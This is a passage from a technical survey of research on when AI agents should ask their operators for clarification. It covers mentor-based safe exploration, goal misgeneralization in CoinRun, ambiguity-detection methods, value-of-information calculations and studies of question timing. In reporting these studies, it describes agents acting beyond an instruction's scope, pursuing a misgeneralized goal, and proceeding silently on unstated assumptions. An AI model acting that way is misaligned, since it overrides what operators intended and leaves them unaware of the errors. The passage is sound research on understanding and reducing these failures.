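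Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero, but they don't show how quickly either happens. The probability of asking at step t could fall as 1/t, or much more slowly as 1/log t, and still be consistent with their result.

Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, provided that a computer could recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. The agent causes E for the first time with probability at most

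(1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model, and c is the ratio of a second model's prior probability to w. The second model is identical to the true one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the agent can't rule out the second one. If β is high enough, the agent includes the second model when it computes the worst case, and so it avoids E or asks the mentor.

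If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep the probability of causing E below 1 per cent. Nobody has to describe E to the agent in advance, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But the same reasoning applies to harmless events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent will also avoid or ask about useful things that are new.

| | Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
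|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infinitely many states, with distances between them | Finitely many states | May depend on the whole history |
| What the agent's set must contain | The mentor's policy | The true environment and advisor, among N hypotheses | The true environment and mentor, in countable sets |
| Requirement on the mentor | None, but the agent only matches the mentor | Avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action | None, but safety depends on the mentor's own conduct |
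| Queries over a horizon T | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | About T^(1/4), times a factor that grows with N | A share that approaches zero at no stated rate |
| Computation | Expensive, because the list of policies is long | Practical only for a short list of hypotheses | Intractable unless the set of models is very simple |

All three approaches need some form of realizability. Kosoy's query bound looks by far the best, but it requires someone to have written a short list that includes the real world. For an agent in an ordinary office, a suitable similarity measure seems easier to obtain than such a list, although neither exists yet.

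### Trained agents that ask for help

Experiments with trained networks show how hard it is to recognise an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and must avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right, so the levels fit two interpretations, "get the coin" and "run to the right". The coin can be anywhere in the test, and earlier experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents tend to learn to run to the right and go past the coin.

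Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask an expert, a second network trained on the test levels, which then chose the next move. They tested each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared success at equal rates of asking. With five of the methods, the agent asked when its probabilities for the possible moves showed uncertainty. All five did better than an agent without help, and none was clearly better than the others.

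However, the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed since training. An agent that has learned to keep running to the right has no reason to be unsure of its next move there.

The researchers then tried a detector of unusual observations, which worked better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen than to the picture itself. But an agent that asked at random did about as well as both versions, and significantly better than the five methods based on uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions help because many of them come early, while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin.

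To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both far outperformed every other method. The controller given the screen asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent's representation left out the coin altogether. If so, no uncertainty measure computed from it could have flagged a misplaced coin.

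*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these findings hold more widely. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, covers 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent that has mastered the training tasks is tested on changed versions of them, and at each step either it or an expert acts. The agent never interacts with the expert during training. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by a fraction of the average reward per step, and the score combines results for several values of that fraction.

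Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 trained policies. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did better than a detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments.

The methods left plenty of room for improvement. When Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the test tasks, with access to the expert, performance rose substantially in 10 environments. Choosing among the existing candidates with perfect foresight helped much less. Most of the methods only compare a single score with a threshold, and they conclude that such rules are too simple to express when an agent needs help.

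The good results from random asking do not show that it is safe for irreversible actions. It works in games where a mistake usually develops over many steps and help at any of them can prevent it. If one particular action is fatal, an agent that asks on a random 10 per cent of steps has only a one in ten chance of asking before that action. The experts in both studies were also programs that answered immediately, and each question carried a fixed penalty or none, which would not be true with a tired operator.

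### What a shown action leaves unsaid

A mentor who shows the agent the right action keeps it safe at that step, but may not teach it what the task is. On the CoinRun training levels, every good move leads toward both the coin and the right-hand wall, so an expert could demonstrate thousands of moves without showing which of the two the agent should pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents ran past the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins, because those levels separated the two goals.

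The controller that asked for help near ledges illustrates the difference. It collected many coins because the expert knew where to jump, but the agent's representation doesn't seem to have distinguished levels with a coin from levels without one. Without the expert, the agent would have run for the wall again.

The same can happen with the coding agent whose free-delivery test fails for an order of exactly £50. If the operator responds by changing the program, the agent sees which edit was right. It still doesn't know whether the shop wants orders of exactly £50 to ship free everywhere or whether the operator prefers to leave tests alone. If the operator instead stated the delivery policy in a sentence, the agent would know which it was and could apply the policy to the checkout page, the confirmation email and the next test.

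## Finding what a written instruction leaves open

A tank classifier learns its task from labelled photographs, but people usually tell a language-model agent what to do in words. The agent has only one instruction and no pool of unlabelled cases that would show where interpretations disagree, so it has to come up with the interpretations itself before it can notice that they call for different actions.

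*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that the same request may be underspecified in one context and complete in another. The request to fix the free-delivery test, for example, would be complete in a project with a written delivery policy.

### Six kinds of gap

*AM-Bench*, the benchmark that compares agents' work under full and partial instructions, sorts gaps in instructions by subject. The *goal* is the result the operator wants. The *context* is the inputs, sources and tools needed to produce it. The *constraints* are limits on what the agent may do or look at. An instruction can omit any of these or state it ambiguously, so that it has several reasonable readings.

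| Subject | Full instruction | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file and submit the number | Pick "a suitable summary" of the file | Names the file but no result |
| Context | Build a sales report from the authoritative source | Use the available sources | Gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
| Constraint | Find meeting times without opening protected profiles | Avoid "clearly secret" material, although a tool's description presents a profile as relevant | Contains no prohibition |

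The last version also invites the agent to use any validation material that looks useful, so it tests how the agent handles a misleading instruction as well as a missing one.

Other researchers define the categories differently. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) defines ambiguity by the programs that a specification allows, so an incomplete specification is always ambiguous too. It also adds a category that AM-Bench lacks, *inconsistent* specifications, whose requirements conflict so that no program can satisfy them all.

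The difference between ambiguous and missing information still matters for detection. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request supports more than one reading, while nothing in the text shows that information is missing. A system can tell that "a suitable summary" is vague by reading it, but to notice that nobody mentioned the protected profiles, it must already suspect that they might be off limits.

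### Asking the model to list the gaps

The method that takes the fewest resources is to ask a language model whether an instruction is ambiguous and what it could mean. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) tried this on ten programming tasks, reviewing each three times. Every task left one known decision open, such as whether counting starts at zero or one.

When the model reviewed only the written requirement, all 30 reviews mentioned the decision that the requirement left open. But the median review listed seven points, and only 17 per cent of the points concerned that decision. When the model reviewed the requirement together with a finished program and its tests, only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned it.

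Some of the other points may have been real gaps too, but an operator who had to settle seven of them for a function a few lines long might as well write the function. Unlike the list, running some programs can show which gaps would change the result.

### Comparing sampled programs

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, start from an assumption about *sampling*, which means drawing several answers from a model with some randomness. They assume that programs sampled for a clear requirement will behave alike, and that programs sampled for an unclear one will behave differently. Their system works as follows:

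1. A language model writes some test inputs, and an ordinary program makes many more by small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same requirement.
3. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs match.
4. If there is only one group, the system returns a program from it. Otherwise, it shows the model one program from each group, and the model works out how they differ and writes questions for the operator.

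Suppose an operator asks for "a function that returns the three best-selling products", and the data give each product's name, units sold and price. The model writes ten programs. One test input lists tea with 90 units sold, coffee with 70, jam with 50, honey with 49 and salt with 20, and all ten programs return tea, coffee and jam. Raising honey's sales to 50 ties it with jam for third place, and the programs now behave in three different ways.

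| Output | Programs | Treatment of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, jam | 6 | Keep the product listed first |
| Tea, coffee, jam, honey | 3 | Keep every tied product |
| Tea, coffee, honey | 1 | Keep the first in alphabetical order |

The resulting question is "If products tie for third place, should the function return all of them, the one listed first, or the first alphabetically?" The system would have missed this ambiguity if no test input had contained a tie.

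With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short programming requirements as ambiguous and wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each. After ten people with Python experience answered the questions, GPT-4 solved 80.8 per cent of all 427 problems at the first attempt, up from 71.0 per cent. However, the participants could see the tests each program had to pass, so they knew the intended result more exactly than many operators would.

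ClarifyGPT asks even if only one program in ten differs from the rest. *Entropy* takes the sizes of the groups into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the samples in group i. The split of 6, 3 and 1 gives 1.30 bits, a split of 9 and 1 gives 0.47, and full agreement gives zero. A builder can have the system ask only when the score is above a cut-off. The samples have to be grouped by meaning, because ten programs that behave identically but differ in their text would otherwise count as ten groups and score 3.32 bits. For answers in ordinary language, the system needs a way to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing.

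### When every sample makes the same assumption

Suppose the operator who asked for the product function wanted the products that bring in the most money, but all ten programs rank by units sold. After the operator answers the question about ties, the new programs all agree, so the system returns a function that still ranks by units sold.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use the term *detrimental semantic collapse* for cases where the programs sampled from a model all behave alike and are all wrong. In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and pieces of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, but the task's author wanted the largest integer.

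One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 basic programming tasks, using versions whose descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. When a model wrote ten programs for each task, all ten behaved alike on 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect. Some of these programs were right, but on 23 to 55 per cent of the tasks all ten behaved alike and were wrong, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for the original descriptions.

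Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations like ClarifyGPT's, with a second language model as the operator. Clarification raised GPT-4.1-mini's success on the ambiguous tasks from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still below the 75.8 per cent it scored with the original descriptions. On 23 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, it returned a wrong program without asking anything. Its questions could also fail to address what the description left open, because they came from differences between its own programs. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat ties, the model will ask about ties.

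Taking more samples helps, at a price. If k samples all behave alike, the probability that the next one will behave differently is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, when

k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

About 300 matching samples are needed to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of another sample differing is at most 1 per cent. Ten matching samples only lower that bound to 26 per cent. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 378 tasks costs about $13 with ten samples per task and $391 with 300. Even 300 samples can reveal only readings that the model sometimes produces, and the operator's may not be among them. An ensemble has the same limitation when its networks share a shortcut.

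Programs sampled for the same task can also disagree when the task has little ambiguity. On a set of competition problems, ten samples included conflicting programs for around half the tasks, although the underspecified descriptions lowered success by less than 5 percentage points. Much of that disagreement probably came from the difficulty of the problems, and asking the operator would not have helped.

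Comparing programs written by different models can reveal more readings of an instruction. Mitsui cites measurements from Orchid, a benchmark of ambiguous programming tasks, in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28 per cent of inputs and two from different models on 57 per cent. Some of the extra disagreement may come from mistakes rather than different readings.

In Mitsui's own method, a model first names a gap, such as whether "best-selling" refers to units or revenue, without waiting for samples to disagree. It then writes two programs meant to differ only on that point, and the system runs both to confirm that some input separates them. In this example, the input could be an expensive product with few sales. On a benchmark of 40 tasks with one planted gap each, two models found a separating input for 92.5 per cent of the gaps. The inputs isolated the planted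 decision in 85 per cent of tasks with one model and 90 per cent with the other. The method avoids the shared assumption if the model names the right gap to begin with, but it doesn't shorten the list of seven points.

### Reading the model's activations

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of ambiguity in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question, rather than in its sampled outputs. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. On three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the probes classified 91 to 97 per cent of the test questions correctly. Much of the signal came from a single neuron in two of the models and from three neurons in the third.

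Zhang and colleagues then took ambiguous questions that the models had answered directly and shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with abstention. With this change, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer for 54 to 93 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and the dataset. This suggests that a model can contain a usable signal that a question is ambiguous and still answer it directly.

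However, the probes may have detected longer questions or place names rather than ambiguity, because the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones with details added. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" gained the words "in Russia". Smaller probes, which used only the one or three key neurons, correctly classified 89 to 99 per cent of 1,000 trivia questions as clear. But trivia questions usually contain plenty of detail too, so this check doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. A probe also gives only a yes or a no, so the system still has to work out what to ask.

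### Models that flag a question and answer it anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared models' judgments of whether a question is ambiguous with how they respond to it. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from Google queries; 575 were ambiguous and 425 were clear. Ten models first answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, checked which answers contained a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous, given a prompt that defined the term.

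| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
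| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Nine of the ten models flagged more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 5 per cent of them. Su and Cardie attribute this gap to training that rewards direct answers.

The "knowing" is weaker than the title suggests, because most models also flagged many clear questions. Qwen2.5-14B flagged clear and ambiguous questions at almost the same rate, so its judgement was of almost no use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, flagging ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. If GPT-4.1 had asked whenever it flagged a question, it would have asked about roughly 434 of the ambiguous questions and 220 of the clear ones. Making models act on their own judgement would therefore replace much of the under-asking with over-asking. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which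 asked most often in practice, asked about 5.4 per cent of the clear questions and a slightly smaller share of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 54 to 67 per cent on clear questions and from 46 to 55 per cent on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3 to 0.3 per cent. Six of the models also flagged fewer ambiguous questions. The models seem to have treated supporting text as a sign that a question was answerable, which is worrying for agents that work with files and search results.

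Su and Cardie's study is limited by its answering prompt, which told the models to answer and did not invite questions. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the identity of two is uncertain because one appendix table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 instead of the 3.5 versions. The study also had no category for answers that state an assumption, which at least lets the operator correct it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) does include this category, separating research agents that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap.

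### Models invited to ask

Models ask more questions when explicitly invited to, but the questions are often poor. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models given only a prompt either asked about every request or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) studied this using a game where the right answer is known. A person describes one of three grids of coloured squares, and the model has to pick it. The researchers first had each model choose five times per round without asking questions, and measured its confidence as the share of choices that agreed. They then repeated the rounds, telling the model to ask when uncertain.

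| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when the grids were easy to tell apart | 6% | 26% |
| Asked when the grids were very similar | 17% | 24% |
| Earlier confidence, all rounds | 99% | 91% |
| Earlier confidence, rounds on which it later asked | 96% | 87% |
| Earlier accuracy, all rounds | 91% | 77% |
| Earlier accuracy, rounds on which it later asked | 71% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini's questions were mostly well placed, since it had been wrong more often on the rounds it asked about. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about easy and hard rounds alike. On the much larger full dataset, its questions were not completely random, because its earlier accuracy was 63 per cent on the rounds it asked about and 71 per cent overall. A smaller Qwen model almost never asked, although it chose correctly only about half the time.

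Only 42 per cent of the larger Qwen model's 116 questions were relevant to the task. For example, when a speaker said that the middle square was dark purple, the model asked which grid the speaker was referring to, which was what it was supposed to work out. One of the researchers answered all 116 questions, giving a clearer description whenever the question was irrelevant, but the model's accuracy on those rounds still fell from 78 to 74 per cent. The model had trouble both choosing what to ask and using the answers.

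The game tests how well models perceive colours as well as how they handle ambiguity. Human listeners, who could talk with the speaker, picked the right grid 92 per cent of the time, so some of the models' difficulty may have come from misreading the colours. Ambiguous text instructions don't require models to perceive colours, but researchers rarely know the operator's intention as exactly as they do in the game.

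### Gaps in scope

Models are especially likely to overlook gaps in *scope*, meaning how much a question or rule is meant to cover. For example, someone asked where fighting happened in the First World War could name a continent, a front or a single battle. Su and Cardie compared the reasons that people and models gave for calling a question ambiguous. Nearly all the models cited scope much less often than people did, and more often cited names shared by several people or things.

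Mitsui found a similar weakness in programming. Whenever a program broke a rule the operator had stated in prose, it was because the model had decided for itself how far the rule extended. In one case, this silently overturned an earlier decision by the operator. Two models compared the wording of the two rules, five times each, and found no conflict. Running a test that recorded the earlier decision exposed the conflict immediately.

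An agent that mistakes the scope of an instruction can change things the operator never mentioned. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions for deploying and maintaining software, and counted actions on the wrong target separately from actions that went too far. Cues about how widely an action's effects could spread only weakly influenced what the agents did. Agents in *AM-Bench* also seldom asked about unclear constraints, many of which concerned what material the agent was allowed to open.

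Ambiguity about scope is probably hard to detect because each reading produces a sensible result. If an operator says "delete the old log files" and the model always takes this to include the backups, ten sampled plans will all delete the backups, and nothing in the instruction suggests another reading.

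## Deciding whether and when to interrupt the operator

An agent that has found a gap in its instructions still has to decide whether to ask about it. Suppose an operator wants a report on a shop's best-selling products. The agent estimates an 80 per cent chance that "best-selling" means by revenue and a 20 per cent chance that it means by units sold. The operator would lose 50 minutes if the report used the wrong ranking, while answering a question would take 5.

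### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected result of acting with the answer, minus the expected result of the best action without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the value of a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current set of probabilities for the interpretations, b_y is the set after the answer y, and V is the expected result of the best action under a given set. The agent should ask the question when the value of the formula is greater than the penalty for asking.

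Without an answer, the agent's best guess is revenue, which loses 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes on average. The answer would prevent that loss, so it is worth 10 minutes, and a question that takes 5 minutes saves a net 5 minutes on average. If the agent can only guess or ask, Chow's rule also says it should ask, because the 20 per cent chance of error exceeds 5/50.

Now suppose the agent can also put both rankings in the report, which takes the operator 8 extra minutes to read under either interpretation. The best action without an answer then takes 8 minutes of the operator's time instead of 10, so the answer is worth only 8 minutes.

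| Price of the question | If the agent can guess or ask | If it can also give both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Ask | Ask |
| 9 minutes | Ask | Give both rankings |
| 12 minutes | Guess revenue | Give both rankings |

The decision also depends on how likely the guess is to be right. If the agent were 90 per cent sure that the operator meant revenue, guessing would waste only 5 minutes on average. The agent would then have no use for the compromise, and a 5-minute question would take as much time as it saved.

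*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that when asking has no drawbacks, getting an answer never lowers the expected result for an agent that updates its probabilities correctly, because the agent can always act as it would have without the answer. If the agent would act the same way after every possible answer, it gains nothing by asking.

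A question can therefore remove a lot of uncertainty and still not be worth asking. If the agent doesn't know which of eight chart colours the operator prefers, an answer removes 3 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.72 bits for the choice between revenue and units. But changing the colour takes seconds, so the agent should pick one without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two aims on ambiguous trivia questions with a simulated user. Their system, REVOIR, asks a question when it expects the answer to improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. A variant asks in order to reduce its uncertainty. Under the same generous limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation and scored 0.553 for correctness, while the variant asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The saving in questions is the clearer result, because the scores had little room to differ: even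 a similar model that was given the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.62.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea in a benchmark for agents that help people plan. An optimisation program computes how much worse the plan could get if a fact stayed unknown. Some hidden facts don't affect the best plan, so the benchmark can detect when an agent asks about something that doesn't matter.

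### Estimating the value with a language model

An agent rarely has exact probabilities or a complete list of answers. Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate them:

1. The model gives a probability for each interpretation.
2. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer under each interpretation.
3. It revises its probabilities for each possible answer, and the program computes the value of the question.
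4. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its price. If no question is worth its price, the agent acts.

They tested the method in a guessing game that mixed two tasks. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases earned 10. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and tuned each rule over nine settings. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best simpler rule. At 0.10, it scored 1.38, against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero.

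A model that correctly calculated the value of its questions would do at least as well on average as one that never asked. The model therefore probably overestimated that value, which is plausible because its stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Both this method and REVOIR also value each question as if the agent had to act immediately after the answer, so they can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

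Someone also has to decide how much weight to give the operator's time. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which doesn't account for operator fatigue.

### How people make the choice

People seem to weigh uncertainty against cost in a similar way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, list only one category (such as soft drinks), or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had four or eight drinks, and customers either clearly tended to prefer one category or were equally likely to want either.

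With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they couldn't guess the preference. With four, uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often they asked. Instead, participants who were uncertain listed all the drinks more often, which is a compromise action like the report with both rankings.

The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, which is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In their model, listing the right category is worth 1, listing the wrong one is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 − δ. If the less likely category has probability ε, the expected regret of the best action is the smaller of ε and δ. The values they fitted to the answers give the following:

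| Drinks | Customer's preference | ε | δ | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 8 | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 4 | Unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With four drinks, regret is the same whether or not the preference is clear, because using the full list takes little effort. The model is a good fit for how often people asked, but it was fitted to the same four conditions it is meant to explain.

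In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask after a request such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was some uncertainty but didn't rise further when there was more, while ratings for acting directly kept falling. When the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, ratings for asking were only about 4 points higher. People may be less sensitive to the stakes than an agent in charge of irreversible actions should be. However, the participants only imagined the consequences, and the researchers didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask.

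### Alternatives to a question

The agent can look for the answer before it interrupts the operator. Suppose asking takes 5 minutes, while searching the shop's earlier reports makes the operator wait 1 minute and settles the matter half the time. Searching first and asking only if the search fails takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average, which is less than the 5 minutes for asking straight away.

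The agent can also take a step that is easy to reverse. If it builds the report so that one setting switches the ranking, a wrong guess might waste 15 minutes instead of 50. Guessing then wastes 0.2 × 15 = 3 minutes on average, which makes it better than asking. Similarly, an agent told to delete old files can move them to a folder and leave them there for a month.

A third option is to state an assumption and proceed, for example by writing "ranked by revenue" at the top of the report. Suppose reading this note takes half a minute, and an operator who notices a wrong assumption loses 6 minutes. If the operator always notices, the average time lost is 0.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.7 minutes. If the operator notices only half the time, the average is 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 50) = 6.1 minutes, and asking would be better. With these numbers, the note is better than a question only if the operator notices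 a wrong assumption more than about 63 per cent of the time.

Finally, the agent can deliver two versions, as with the two rankings. This works for one or two gaps, but three independent gaps with two readings each produce eight versions.

The October 2026 study *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tests what three deep research agents do when nobody tells them that a request may be incomplete. These agents search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. The researchers first collected 176 pairs of queries in which a person received an unsatisfactory report and asked again with more information. The first query lacked limits on scope in 45 per cent of pairs, precise terms in 37 per cent and preferences about the answer in 33 per cent. The researchers then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in questions from three benchmarks, and sorted the agents' responses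 into "ask", "assume" and "unaware".

When all the applicable details were missing, the shares of responses were as follows, with each range covering the three benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

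On one benchmark, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 with complete questions and from 0.22 to 0.33 with incomplete ones. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so a reader could check every source without discovering the problem. In one case, the full question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

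For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss. The researchers suggest that agents may notice only the larger gaps, which would lower their scores anyway. Reports also earned no credit for a note that lets the reader catch a mistake.

### When an answer comes too late

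The value of an answer changes as the work proceeds. An agent that has already built most of a report around revenue gains less from learning that the operator wanted units. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent's actions up to time t have committed it to a guess about the missing information. If an answer is worth 10 minutes at the start, it is worth at most 4 minutes once C reaches 0.6, so a question that takes 5 minutes is no longer worth asking. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions.

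To measure the effect, the researchers took 84 task variants with information missing and supplied it at fixed points, a method they call *forced injection*. The agent could not ask for the information. The researchers first counted how many actions each model took with full instructions, then inserted the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of that number, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In two further conditions, the agent either had full instructions from the start or never received the missing fact.

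The models, all from late 2025, were GPT-5.2 (the 11 December version), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one benchmark, DeepSeek V3.2. MCP-Atlas tests software tool use, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs. "Input" means where to find the data, and "context" means background knowledge. A case is one model on one task variant, and the figures give the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

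| Benchmark | Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas | Context | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
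| TheAgentCompany | Input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| TheAgentCompany | Constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Context | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas, where supplying the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task raised success by 38 percentage points over never supplying it. Supplying it at 30 per cent raised success by only 10 points. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 per cent point comes after the first action or two, and the agent needs to settle the goal by then.

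Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays valuable until about halfway through a task, because an agent can find some of it by exploring. The evidence for this later window is weaker. On MCP-Atlas, the advantage at the halfway point is 3 percentage points, or about one case in 28.

The researchers also claim in their summary that an answer in the second half of a task leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints helped. Even 90 per cent of the way through the task, supplying the goal raised success from 46 to 71 per cent. Perhaps agents can rewrite code more easily than they can undo other work. But most of the groups are small, and after correcting for multiple comparisons the researchers found a significant benefit only for goals and constraints whose absence makes the task fail, and only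 up to the 30 per cent point.

Late answers wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the answer that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from zero when the answer came at the 10 per cent point to 21.7 per cent when it came at the 90 per cent point. This is an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions may have taught the agent something useful.

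The researchers then let three of the models decide for themselves whether and when to ask questions, in 100 sessions per model on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany. In the prompt, they warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask a simulated user for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
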